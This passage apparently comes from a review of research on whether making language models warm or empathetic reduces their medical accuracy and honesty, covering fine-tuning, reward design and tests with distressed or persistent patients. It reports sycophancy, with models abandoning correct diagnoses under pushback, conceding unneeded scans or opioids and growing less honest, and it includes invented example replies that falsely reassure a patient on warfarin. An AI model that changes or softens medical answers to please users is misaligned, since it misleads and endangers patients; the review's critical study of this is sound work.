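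Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the tasks a model later faces. The training data were long, rambling chats and the tests were single questions with definite answers, so a model that adapts to the chats may get worse at answering the questions.

The results on other tests were more mixed. On TriviaQA, the warm versions of Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B each scored four points below the versions trained on original replies, while the warm DeepSeek-R1 scored nine points above. TriviaQA answers were marked by exact match in this experiment, so a chatty answer could have lost marks for its phrasing.

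The paper also gives two different MedQA scores for Llama-8B before training, 0.59 in the fine-tuning results and 0.55 in a separate experiment on prompts, although the model's scores on the other ten tests match. If 0.55 is correct, neither kind of training lowered Llama-8B's MedQA score. The comparison between the warm and original replies would be the same either way.

### Training on the kind of question the test asks

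If distribution shift is the problem, training on datasets that resemble the tests should reduce it. Shi and colleagues therefore collected 4,803 examples from such datasets, including 500 practice questions from MedQA and 500 medical reasoning problems, and had GPT-4o write warm answers to all of them. The table shows each model's scores before and after this training. MASK, the source of Ibrahim and colleagues' Disinfo questions, tests whether a model stays honest under pressure to say something false.

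| Model | MedQA | Empathy (CounselBench) | Honesty (MASK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.59 → 0.59 | 3.47 → 3.61 | 0.50 → 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.66 → 0.68 | 3.95 → 3.56 | 0.31 → 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 → 0.66 | 3.55 → 3.64 | 0.68 → 0.55 |

MedQA accuracy barely changed, which fits the distribution-shift explanation. But the models had just been trained on MedQA questions, and that training could have offset a loss caused by warmth. Shi and colleagues didn't train a version on neutral answers to the same questions, so their experiment can't separate the two effects.

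The training also added little empathy. CounselBench scores rose by 0.14 and 0.09 points in two models and fell by 0.39 in the third. The researchers attribute this inconsistency to CounselBench's narrow subject matter and its use of a model judge. But the warm chats had raised the same score by 0.81 in Llama-8B and 0.94 in DeepSeek-R1. Preserving accuracy is less impressive if the method barely changes empathy.

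All three models became less honest on MASK after training with a uniformly warm tone. Shi and colleagues also trained versions on the same questions with a tone suited to each subject, such as professional for medicine and firm for correcting mistakes. These versions scored 0.42, 0.51 and 0.62 for honesty, each higher than its uniformly warm counterpart. The size of the difference is uncertain because MASK has only 125 questions and its scores moved erratically in these experiments. But the result suggests that tone can affect honesty even when the training data suit the task.

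The professional tone did not help with medical questions. On MedQA, the models trained with varied tones scored two to four points lower than the uniformly warm ones.

### Adding warmth with a prompt

A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't cause the kind of damage that fine-tuning does. If a warm prompt lowers accuracy, the cause must be something about the prompt.

Ibrahim and colleagues gave their warmth instructions as a system prompt to Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. The effects were smaller and less consistent than those of fine-tuning. In the earlier version of the paper, the prompt lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 4.1 points on plain questions (from 82.6% to 78.5%) and by 9.3 points when the user stated a false belief. But it raised Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions from 78.1% to 82.5%.

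Shi and colleagues tried the same prompt and seven of their own on Llama-8B and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. The table shows six of the eight prompts. Medical reasoning is the share of 700 Medical-o1 questions answered correctly, and empathy is the CounselBench rating.

| System prompt | Llama-8B: medical reasoning | Llama-8B: empathy | GPT-4o-mini: medical reasoning | GPT-4o-mini: empathy |
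|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, no emotional language | 0.434 | 3.47 | 0.609 | 3.67 |
| Light empathy | 0.439 | 3.75 | 0.611 | 3.91 |
| Moderate empathy | 0.396 | 4.04 | 0.636 | 4.18 |
| Extreme empathy | 0.337 | 4.69 | 0.621 | 4.73 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues' warm prompt | 0.217 | 4.67 | 0.633 | 4.34 |
| Accuracy first, warmth second | 0.467 | 3.78 | 0.614 | 3.79 |

Llama-8B shows a clear trade-off. Light empathy did not reduce its medical reasoning, but each further increase did, and Ibrahim and colleagues' prompt halved it. No fine-tuning was involved, so it can't explain the decline. This is the best evidence in Shi and colleagues' paper that warmth, or at least the instruction to be warm, can make a model worse at medicine.

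The wording of the instruction also matters. The "extreme" prompt and Ibrahim and colleagues' prompt produced almost the same empathy in Llama-8B, but accuracy fell far more with the latter. Ibrahim and colleagues' prompt is a long list of instructions on how to sound like a close friend, and a small model may struggle to follow it while solving a medical problem. The prompt that put accuracy first did better than the minimal prompt in both empathy and accuracy.

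None of these prompts hurt GPT-4o-mini's medical reasoning, even when its empathy rose by more than a point. On MedQA, Ibrahim and colleagues' prompt lowered the model's score only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.732. For this model, developers could set the tone and the medical content almost independently.

Developers can also make a model warmer by shifting its internal activity while it writes. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) did this in Llama 2 7B. Sycophancy barely changed (85.0 to 84.5), but warmth rose only from 61.5 to 66.0.

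### Why the two fine-tuning studies disagree

Cold training did no harm in one study, while training on the original replies did a lot of harm in the other. Both results can be right because the experiments differed in several ways.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o | Three, all about 8 billion weights |
| Training conversations | 1,617 | 15,870 |
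| Passes through the data | 2 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 (open models) | 0.00002 |
| MedQA format | Written answer | Multiple choice |
| Control | Replies rewritten to be cold | Original replies |

Shi and colleagues trained their models more heavily than Ibrahim and colleagues trained their open models. If each conversation counts as one example, Shi's models went through about 500 updates, compared with about 200 for Ibrahim's, and the learning rate was twice as high. More and larger updates can cause more general damage to a model. With lighter training, that damage might be too small to notice, and the effect of warmth would be easier to see.

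Small models may also be more fragile. Among Ibrahim and colleagues' models, only Llama-8B had a large loss on MMLU. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on warm, calming replies, and all four lost between 1.5 and 3.9 points on MMLU. They had no neutral version to compare on that exam, so the share of the loss due to warmth is unknown. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned only small models, while Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models were all larger.

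Both groups fine-tuned Llama-8B and got similar results on plain questions. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm version lost only 0.3 points on average across the four tests, and Shi and colleagues' warm version scored one point below their neutral one on MedQA. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, Llama-8B's large losses appeared when users were sad or mistaken. Shi and colleagues tested emotional messages with a benchmark called EMOFACT, but not on the models they had trained on the chats.

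Question format could matter a great deal, since multiple choice gives a model no opportunity to soften a diagnosis or agree with a worried relative. After warmth training, Ibrahim and colleagues' larger models mostly kept their scores on the multiple-choice MMLU but made more errors in written answers to MedQA. A multiple-choice test might therefore miss errors that appear in written answers. It could also make a warm model look less accurate than it is, because warmth training can make a model worse at giving its answer in the required format. Cheung and Yang avoided multiple choice in their safety tests for this reason.

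But format can't be the whole explanation, because Shi and colleagues also found a difference of at most two points between the warm and neutral models on Medical-o1, which requires written answers.

The two controls may also bias the comparison in opposite directions. Cold replies are concise and factual, so training on them may improve a model and make warmth look more harmful than it is. Shi and colleagues took their neutral replies directly from users' old ChatGPT conversations, but used GPT-4o to rewrite the warm ones. If GPT-4o also improved the replies while making them warmer, that could have hidden some of the harm from warmth. This might be why the warm version of DeepSeek-R1 did better than the neutral one on several tests.

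Neither paper's broadest claim holds up. Shi and colleagues' conclusion that warmth isn't the root cause of the accuracy loss fits their results for small models after heavy training, but not their prompt experiment with Llama-8B. Ibrahim and colleagues have good evidence that warm training reduces accuracy more than cold training in Qwen-32B and Llama-70B, but they can't say how much of the loss would remain if they compared warm training with neutral training.

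### An experiment that would settle it

The easiest useful test would be to fine-tune Qwen-32B on Ibrahim and colleagues' 1,617 conversations with the original replies, using their settings and their written questions. Qwen-32B lost 9.7 points on plain questions after warm training and almost nothing after cold training. Distribution shift would be the better explanation if the model also lost about ten points after this neutral training, and warmth would be the better explanation if it lost almost nothing.

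A fuller experiment would train copies of several models, small and large, on four versions of the same conversations:

- the original replies
- replies that GPT-4o had reworded without changing the tone
- cold replies
- warm replies

Both studies lack a control set of replies reworded without added warmth. These replies would go through the same rewriting as the warm ones, so a difference between the two sets would be due to tone. Comparing the reworded replies with the originals would show the effect of rewriting alone.

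Every copy should answer the same medical questions in both formats, with and without a sad remark or a false belief. People who don't know which copy wrote a reply should rate its empathy. The researchers would need far more than 500 questions. If only one of two copies was right on about 15% of questions, reliably detecting a two-point gap in accuracy would take roughly 3,000 questions. Repeating each training run a few times would show how much the results vary by chance.

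The experiment should include current models. The two groups tested only models from 2024 and 2025, the most capable being a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. GPT-4o's accuracy on plain questions fell four points after warm training, and GPT-4o-mini lost little or no accuracy on medical questions with a warm prompt. Stronger models may therefore lose less accuracy when instructed to be warm, but size alone doesn't predict how much they lose from fine-tuning, since Mistral-Small lost far more on plain questions than the smaller Llama-8B.

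## Training with separate rewards for accuracy and empathy

Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate warm replies but does not penalise medical errors in them. Reinforcement learning can penalise medical errors, because a judge can score each of the model's own replies for both accuracy and empathy. But training needs a single number per reply, so the developer has to choose how to combine the two scores.

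A common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several replies to the same message, and the algorithm compares each reply's reward *r* with the group's average:

Advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It usually also penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point.

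### Weighted sums and thresholds

The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted sum:

*R* = *w*<sub>A</sub> × accuracy + *w*<sub>E</sub> × empathy

Suppose the judge scores both qualities from −5 to +5, and the developer gives accuracy a weight of 1 and empathy a weight of 0.5. Dividing the weighted total by its maximum, 7.5, puts the reward between −1 and 1. The table gives invented scores for three replies to the patient who took ibuprofen with warfarin.

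| Reply | Accuracy | Empathy | Weighted sum | With a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold: stop the ibuprofen and call a pharmacist today | 3 | −4 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Warm, with the same advice | 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Warm: stop the ibuprofen, but there's no need to call anyone | −1 | 5 | 0.20 | −0.75 |

The weighted sum is higher for the warm, wrong reply than for the cold, accurate one. With these weights, each point of empathy offsets half a point of accuracy. The wrong reply is four points less accurate, but its nine-point lead in empathy offsets 4.5 points of accuracy.

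The last column adds a threshold that a reply must pass before its empathy counts:

*R* = −0.75 if accuracy is below 0; otherwise *R* = the weighted sum

If GRPO compared these three replies, the weighted sum would put the cold, accurate reply below the group's average of 0.33, and training would discourage it even more than the wrong one. With the threshold, the average would fall to 0.02, so training would slightly encourage the cold reply and strongly discourage the wrong one. A developer could also fix this example by lowering the weight for empathy, but then training would do less to make the model kinder.

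A threshold still allows trade-offs above it, and it depends on the judge detecting the error. If the judge scored the wrong reply 0 for accuracy instead of −1, the reply's reward would rise from −0.75 to 0.33, and it would again beat the cold, accurate reply.

Outside medicine, training chatbots on a simple sum of rewards has worked poorly. In *One Model, Multiple Goals*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a sales chatbot on the sum of a reward for correct reasoning and a reward for good replies, and it did worse on both than models trained on one reward at a time. In *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that fixed, equal weights for soothing and guiding users worked less well than weights that changed with the user's needs.

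Some evidence suggests that conditional rewards work better. In *MedAction* (2026), a diagnostic system was rewarded for ordering a test only if its leading diagnosis then moved no further from the truth. The diagnosis moved away from the truth after 4.6% of tests with this reward, compared with 15.2% when the reward depended only on ordering the right tests. *EchoChat* (2026) applies the same principle to empathy in spoken conversation by rewarding a model's plan for supporting someone only if the model has first recognised their emotion and plausibly inferred their state of mind.

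### Doctor-R1

Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor-R1*, used a threshold to train a medical chatbot. They started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and trained it on 100,000 simulated consultations. A second copy of Qwen3-8B played the patient, and a third judged each turn on eight qualities, scoring each from −5 to +5. The reward for a turn was:

- −1.0 if the safety score was negative
- −0.75 if the turn was safe but its score for reasoning or medical accuracy was negative
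- otherwise, a weighted average of all eight scores, scaled to between −1 and 1

A turn that failed on safety, reasoning or accuracy therefore got the same penalty no matter how empathetic it was. Lai and colleagues chose this design because an ordinary average can hide a catastrophic error behind good scores for everything else. At the end of each consultation, the model received a separate reward of 1 for a correct diagnosis, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one.

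Empathy had a weight of 0.5 out of a total of 6.2, so moving from the worst possible empathy score to the best added only 0.16 to a turn's reward. The judge's definition of empathy was simple and reassuring language, so false reassurance could earn credit if the judge failed to mark it down for safety or accuracy.

The table compares Doctor-R1 with the original model and with a version trained without the turn reward. The MAQuE benchmark uses consultations with simulated patients, and a model judge scores empathy.

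| Measure | Qwen3-8B | No turn reward | Doctor-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench accuracy | 28.6 | 34.4 | 37.8 |
| HealthBench communication quality | 49.4 | 60.0 | 64.2 |
| MAQuE accuracy | 49.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 |
| MAQuE empathy | 43.2 | 63.2 | 93.8 |

Doctor-R1's accuracy and empathy both rose, and the turn reward contributed to both. But the turn reward covers safety, reasoning and accuracy as well as empathy, so removing all of it doesn't isolate the effect of the empathy part. Doctor-R1's score on 200 MedQA questions also rose, from 63.5% to 83.5%, so the training doesn't seem to have damaged its medical knowledge.

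Lai and colleagues tested that more directly by training one version with no weight on empathy or humility (admitting uncertainty) and another with no threshold.

| Version | Empathy (1–5) | HealthBench emergencies | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 4.39 | 54.4 | 0.8% |
| No weight on empathy or humility | 3.88 | 54.3 | 1.0% |
| No threshold | 4.19 | 52.7 | 1.8% |

Rewarding empathy and humility raised empathy by half a point and barely changed how well the model handled emergencies. This is the best evidence from these reward experiments that developers can raise empathy separately. However, Lai and colleagues don't report medical accuracy for this comparison. They also tried only two weights for empathy, 0 and 0.5, and larger weights might reveal a trade-off.

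The threshold didn't reduce empathy, and the model gave fewer unsafe replies with it (0.8% versus 1.8%). But the test had only 500 cases, so the difference is probably four unsafe replies versus nine, which could easily be chance.

The judge is a bigger problem. Lai and colleagues used their own judge for the empathy and safety scores in this comparison, and the model had been trained to score well on it. On 40 cases, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.24 with those of two doctors, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A judge whose scores match doctors' scores so weakly will probably miss some medical errors that should trigger the penalty and penalise some correct replies.

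Other judges support the overall result. GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench replies, and five people without medical training preferred Doctor-R1's conversations for empathy over those of four other models. The two doctors gave Doctor-R1 4.0 out of 5 for medical accuracy, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5 and 4.5 for Baichuan-M2, a medical model four times its size. But they didn't rate the versions without the threshold or the empathy reward.

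The paper also seems to contain a copying error. It gives identical scores on all 13 HealthBench measures for a version trained with a different algorithm and for one that used a simpler method of retrieving past consultations.

### Preference pairs

Developers can also combine accuracy and empathy without scoring either, by having a person or a model choose the better of two replies to the same message. *PrivMedChat* (2026) describes the standard next step of training a reward model to score the preferred reply higher. This produces a single ranking that reflects safety, correctness, empathy and anything else that influenced the choices. If raters often choose warm replies with small errors, they in effect give empathy a high weight, even though nobody has to set one explicitly.

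Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves. For a preferred reply *y*⁺ and a rejected reply *y*⁻, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

Loss = −log σ( β × [ log( *P*(*y*⁺) / *P*₀(*y*⁺) ) − log( *P*(*y*⁻) / *P*₀(*y*⁻) ) ] )

*P* is the model's current probability of giving a reply, and *P*₀ is its probability before training. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

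This formula doesn't measure whether a reply is medically true. The model learns from every difference between the two replies, including those the developer didn't intend. If the replies are equally accurate, the model learns little about accuracy from them. If the warm reply contains an invented fact, training makes that fact more likely too.

### Friendly answers against rude ones

In *Empathy by Design*, Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train three small models to answer questions from people caring for relatives with dementia. They built the preference pairs by having a language model answer each of 1,000 questions in two ways.

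| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Friendly and sympathetic | Rude and cold |
| Language | Simple but accurate | Complex but accurate |
| Medication and supplements | Do not prescribe | Prescribe |
| Length | 100 tokens | 200 tokens |

The answers in these pairs differ in more than tone. They also differ in whether they recommend a drug, which is medical content, and the preferred answers are simpler and half as long. The instructions asked for accurate terminology in both answers, so the pairs weren't designed to teach the models to prefer true claims to false ones.

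Even so, both correctness and empathy rose in all three models. A model judge scored both from 0 to 1.

| Model | Correctness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.730 → 0.782 | 0.696 → 0.725 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.522 → 0.720 | 0.522 → 0.720 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.706 → 0.755 | 0.707 → 0.756 |

The scores are hard to trust. DeepSeek's correctness and empathy scores are identical to three decimal places before and after training, and Mistral's differ by 0.001. Perhaps someone copied the numbers into the wrong table, or the judge rated overall quality for both scores. In the paper's text, Llama's empathy score also rises from 0.71 to 0.83, which is four times the gain in the paper's table.

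"Correctness" here means agreement with reference answers, which a language model wrote from peer-reviewed sources on caregiving. No clinician checked the chatbots' answers against medical evidence. Two other measures of factuality also rose, but they used the same references. Shorter answers that avoid recommending drugs make fewer claims that could contradict a reference, which may partly explain the models' higher scores. Umucu and colleagues warn that training for simplicity and reassurance could reduce medical precision.

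### Soothing rewrites against doctors' own replies

*Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* describes preference pairs built from about 50,000 consultations that GPT-4o mini had rewritten to make the patient sound fearful, anxious, embarrassed, frustrated or distrustful. In each pair, a soothing rewrite of the doctor's reply was preferred over the original.

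This choice is risky because it trains the model away from what a doctor actually wrote, including any warning that the rewrite dropped.

The researchers used these data to train a very small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion weights. They compared DPO with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which learns from replies individually labelled good or bad. A model trained to recognise emotion scored how empathetic, comforting and reassuring the replies were, and the table gives the average. Word overlap is BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of a reply's words that also appear in the doctor's original.

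| Version | Soothing language | Word overlap with the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.54 | 12.8 |
| Prompted to be empathetic | 0.64 | 12.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.64 | 27.3 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 23.8 |
| KTO | 0.63 | 27.5 |

DPO produced the most soothing replies, but they overlapped less with the doctors' replies than those from supervised fine-tuning or KTO. The researchers treat overlap as a measure of medical knowledge and conclude that the latter two methods balance knowledge and comfort better. Prompting alone achieved most of the gain in soothing language.

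Word overlap is a poor measure of medical accuracy. "Take ibuprofen with warfarin" and "Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin" differ by one word. Overlap can also rise simply because a model has learned to imitate the length and phrasing of the doctors' replies.

The paper's sample replies contain serious errors. One patient fears HIV after a condom broke, and has tested negative several times over the past three months. The DPO model's reply offers antiretroviral drugs to reduce the risk, although preventive treatment has to start within 72 hours of exposure. The reply from the supervised fine-tuning model says that "not everyone with HIV will develop HIV", which makes no sense. Another patient, who took an antidepressant for only a few days, has burning feet. The KTO model's reply suggests nerve damage from long-term use of the drug, while the DPO model's reply offers sympathy and an appointment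 but no explanation. All these replies sound kind, and the overlap scores do not reflect the errors.

A one-billion-parameter model would probably make medical mistakes whatever its tone, so the examples don't show that preference training caused the mistakes. Even so, the mistakes mean the study can't support its claim to have preserved accurate medical knowledge.

### A reward centred on empathy

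Shi and colleagues tested what happens when a reward is mostly about empathy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 3,000 messages from everyday emotional conversations. For each message, the model wrote a short analysis of the user's feelings and then a reply. Another model judged how well the analysis captured the user's point of view (*e*₁), how warmly the reply expressed itself (*e*₂) and whether it met the user's unspoken needs (*e*₃). The reward was:

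*R* = 3 / (1/*e*₁ + 1/*e*₂ + 1/*e*₃) + 0.5 × *Q* − 0.001 × (tokens beyond 768)

The first term is the harmonic mean of the three empathy scores, which falls sharply if any one of them is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a harmonic mean of 0.54. So a warm reply that misses what the user needs can't score well for empathy.

Accuracy had no such protection. It was one of five qualities in *Q*, along with effectiveness, clarity, efficiency and objectivity, and the judge assessed it without reference answers.

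| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy (CounselBench, 1–5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Medical reasoning (Medical-o1) | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Empathy rose by a third of a point, while factual recall and honesty each fell by about six percentage points. Medical accuracy barely changed, but the drop in honesty is worrying in a health chatbot because patients sometimes press for the answer they want to hear.

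The drop on TriviaQA is about 30 of 500 questions, which is unlikely to be chance. The drop on MASK is only seven or eight of 125. Shi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary because it covers one model, one reward and one training run.

It also lacks the control they consider essential for fine-tuning. They didn't train a second copy on the same messages with a reward for something other than empathy, so the losses could come from reinforcement learning on emotional small talk in general, just as they argue that the losses in other experiments came from fine-tuning on unsuitable conversations.

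Bo and colleagues' results suggest that such losses are avoidable. They trained the same model with GRPO to give emotional support, rewarding it for both relieving distress and helping users think about their problems. Its scores on general tests of maths, common sense and knowledge stayed close to the original model's on most tasks. However, they trained for only 80 steps, compared with 500, and didn't test medical accuracy or honesty under pressure.

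## How models answer distressed or mistaken patients

Most of the tests described so far use neutral questions. Real patients are often frightened, hopeful or convinced of something they have read, and a chatbot has to respond to that as well as to the medical question. A warm model may answer neutral questions well and make mistakes only when a patient has a fear to soothe or a belief to agree with. These invented accuracy scores show how a test could miss the problem.

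| | Neutral question | Frightened patient |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral model** | 90% | 88% |
| **Warm model** | 90% | 78% |

Here warmth doesn't affect accuracy on neutral questions but lowers it by ten percentage points with frightened patients. Detecting this requires testing both the warm and the original model on both kinds of message. Ibrahim and colleagues did so and found that sadness and false beliefs widened the accuracy gap between their warm models and the originals. Most other studies vary only the patient's message, not the model's tone, so they can show that distress or pressure affects the answers, but not that a warm tone is the reason.

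### Three kinds of failure

Suppose the patient who took ibuprofen with warfarin adds, "I've read that a couple of days can't hurt. Please tell me that's right." The correct advice is still to stop the ibuprofen and call a doctor or pharmacist today. There are three ways a kind reply could fail to give that advice.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The medical answer changes | "You're right, a couple of days won't hurt. Carry on with both and try to rest." |
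| The model withholds the answer | "I'm so sorry you're this frightened. Would you like the number of a helpline?" |
| The model softens the answer until it misleads | "Try not to worry. Some people avoid taking the two together, so you could mention it at your next appointment." |

Multiple-choice tests mostly detect changed answers. In a written test, a marker would probably count the helpline reply as wrong, although it contains no false medical claim. The softened reply might pass, because it never says the combination is safe.

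### EMOFACT

Shi and colleagues built a benchmark called EMOFACT to test whether emotional messages make models less accurate. They took 1,664 questions from ten existing benchmarks and made eight versions of each by adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after the question. The correct answer was the same in every version. Only 300 of the original questions were medical: 200 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and 100 from Medical-o1, which requires written answers.

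The table shows the share of Medical-o1 questions that each model answered correctly. The models are Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1, and versions of them fine-tuned on questions resembling the tests.

| Model version | No emotion | Emotion before question | Emotion after question | Average with emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, original | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Llama-8B, warm | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
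| Llama-8B, tone suited to subject | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1, warm | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1, tone suited to subject | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Five of the six versions did worse with emotional messages, but only the original Llama's drop is large enough to be convincing. The others changed by three to six points on 100 questions. On MedQA, the changes ranged from a loss of three points to a gain of four.

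Nearly all of the original Llama's loss came from emotional sentences placed after the question. The model sometimes responded to these messages with crisis-support resources instead of an answer, so at least part of the loss came from questions it didn't answer. One of the added sentences describes "drowning in despair with no way to break free", and a model could easily treat this as the real request when it comes last. A good reply would offer support and also answer the question.

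The original Llama scored 0.25 with desperate sentences, 0.26 with angry ones, 0.29 with sad ones and 0.39 with happy ones. The original DeepSeek did worst with sad sentences, at 0.42.

On the MASK honesty test, all six versions scored 5 to 24 points higher with emotional messages. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotion makes models respond more carefully, but evasion could also explain the higher scores. If a user asks for an article claiming that the moon landing was a hoax and then mentions despair, a model that replies only to the despair has not lied. The original Llama's results fit this explanation well, because putting the emotion after the question raised its honesty score by 24 points and lowered its medical score by 26, while putting it before the question changed each by one point.

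The warm Llama lost four points on Medical-o1, while the original lost 14. This seems to contradict Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that warm training made models worse with sad users. But the warm Llama's training included medical questions, which may have taught it to answer them whatever else the message contained. The version with a professional tone for medicine trained on the same questions and also lost only four points.

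EMOFACT's emotional sentences usually have nothing to do with the question. It doesn't test cases where the medical answer could confirm or relieve the patient's fear, as when someone who took ibuprofen with warfarin is afraid of bleeding. Models are probably more likely to change or soften their answers in those cases.

### Short emotional openings

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects. They put a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks, including MedQA. They tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, all larger than any model Shi and colleagues tested. Accuracy on MedQA stayed close to its usual level with every emotion.

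Stronger wording, such as "I am extremely afraid" instead of "I am afraid", barely changed accuracy on MedQA. The researchers also had four graduate students write emotional sentences for 250 MedQA questions, in case GPT-4o's were unrealistic. Qwen3-14B scored about the same with the students' sentences as with GPT-4o's. The largest effects were on a benchmark about social situations, where the same emotion could raise one model's score and lower another's.

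These results agree with EMOFACT where the two designs overlap. Both studies found small changes on multiple-choice medical questions, and the original Llama-8B lost almost no accuracy on written answers when the emotion came first. It lost much more on written answers when the emotion came last, a combination that Zhao and colleagues didn't test in medicine. They did vary the position of the emotion in school maths problems, and this never changed accuracy by more than two points.

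Paraphrasing the maths problems lowered accuracy more, by one to eight points. That may be a better guide to real messages, in which fear affects which symptoms patients mention and how they describe them, and isn't usually confined to one sentence before a clearly written question.

A stable accuracy score can also hide changes in individual answers. If an emotional sentence causes a model to fix five wrong answers and make errors in five that were right, its accuracy stays the same even though five patients are worse off.

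### Leading questions about treatments

Patients also reveal what they hope or fear through the way they ask. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of phrasing by asking eight models about the same treatment in opposite ways, such as "Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?" They gave the models the same clinical trial summaries each time, so the evidence didn't change.

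Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each answer's conclusion about the treatment's effect as higher, lower, the same or uncertain. The researchers counted how often the two answers in a pair reached the same conclusion. Because a model's answers to the same question can vary, they also asked the positive version twice. The table shows the average agreement across the models.

| Questions | Positive version asked twice | Positive and negative versions |
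|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 75.5% | 71.9% |
| Technical language | 76.1% | 71.5% |
| Technical, single message | 75.4% | 72.4% |
| Technical, four-message conversation | 78.4% | 70.7% |

These figures measure whether a model's two answers agreed with each other, not whether they agreed with the evidence. Opposite framing lowered agreement by about four percentage points in both plain and technical language. The models contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time even when asked the same question twice, so most of the inconsistency did not come from framing.

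The study doesn't establish that models tell patients what they want to hear. Agreement between answers would also fall if the wording "How ineffective is X?" confused the models. The researchers could have tested this by asking the negative version twice, but they repeated only the positive one.

The conversations come closer to real persuasion. The patient asks about a treatment, reports a friend's good or bad experience with it, asks for confirmation that it is safe or dangerous, and finally thanks the model for its supposed recommendation. The gap in agreement was 7.7 points in these conversations, compared with 3.0 for single messages. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) measured sycophancy directly and found a similar pattern, with sycophantic replies making up 6.99% of medical replies in conversations of several turns and 2.53% in single exchanges.

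### Patients who keep disagreeing

Pressure has much larger effects when the patient openly rejects the answer. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had ten models diagnose 897 clinical cases and answer 1,000 yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical research. A simulated user then objected four times, first with mild confusion, then a misconception, then a personal anecdote and finally open doubt about the AI.

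They measured resistance at each stage:

Resistance(*t*) = cases in which the model has kept its answer through objection *t* / all cases

The table shows the results for six of the models.

| Model | Diagnoses kept after one objection | Diagnoses kept after four | Research answers kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9% | 94.2% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.2% | 81.3% | 49.7% |
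| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 83.3% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 38.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1% | 16.1% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.2% | 4.7% | 14.3% |

The two Claude models dropped more than half of their diagnoses after a user merely expressed confusion, even though the instructions for follow-up replies required every model to be "consistent".

The comparison between companies is not entirely fair because the researchers limited Claude's replies to 300 tokens and left its extended reasoning off, while the other models ran with their default settings. The results also depended on the judge. Replacing o4-mini with Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the number of changed diagnoses for every model, though the order of the companies stayed the same.

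A model that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake, so Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, recommend recording changes towards the truth and away from it separately. Kim and colleagues did this for the research questions. GPT-5 dropped 88.4% of its correct answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones, so it was 2.7 times as likely to keep a wrong answer as a correct one. For GPT-4.1 the ratio was 5.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model more likely to keep correct answers than wrong ones.

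The models kept more wrong answers than correct ones, which Kim and colleagues interpret as misplaced confidence, but a preference for "maybe" may be a simpler explanation. They noticed that OpenAI's models tended to choose "maybe" and stay with it. A user has less to object to in "maybe" than in a firm "yes" or "no". If most of the "maybe" answers were wrong, this would explain the result without the models being any more confident in their wrong answers.

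Patients may also press for a particular treatment. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) simulated emergency patients who asked 20 models for care they didn't need. Individual models gave in anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. They agreed to unnecessary scans more often than to opioids (38.8% against 25.0%). More capable models weren't reliably better at refusing.

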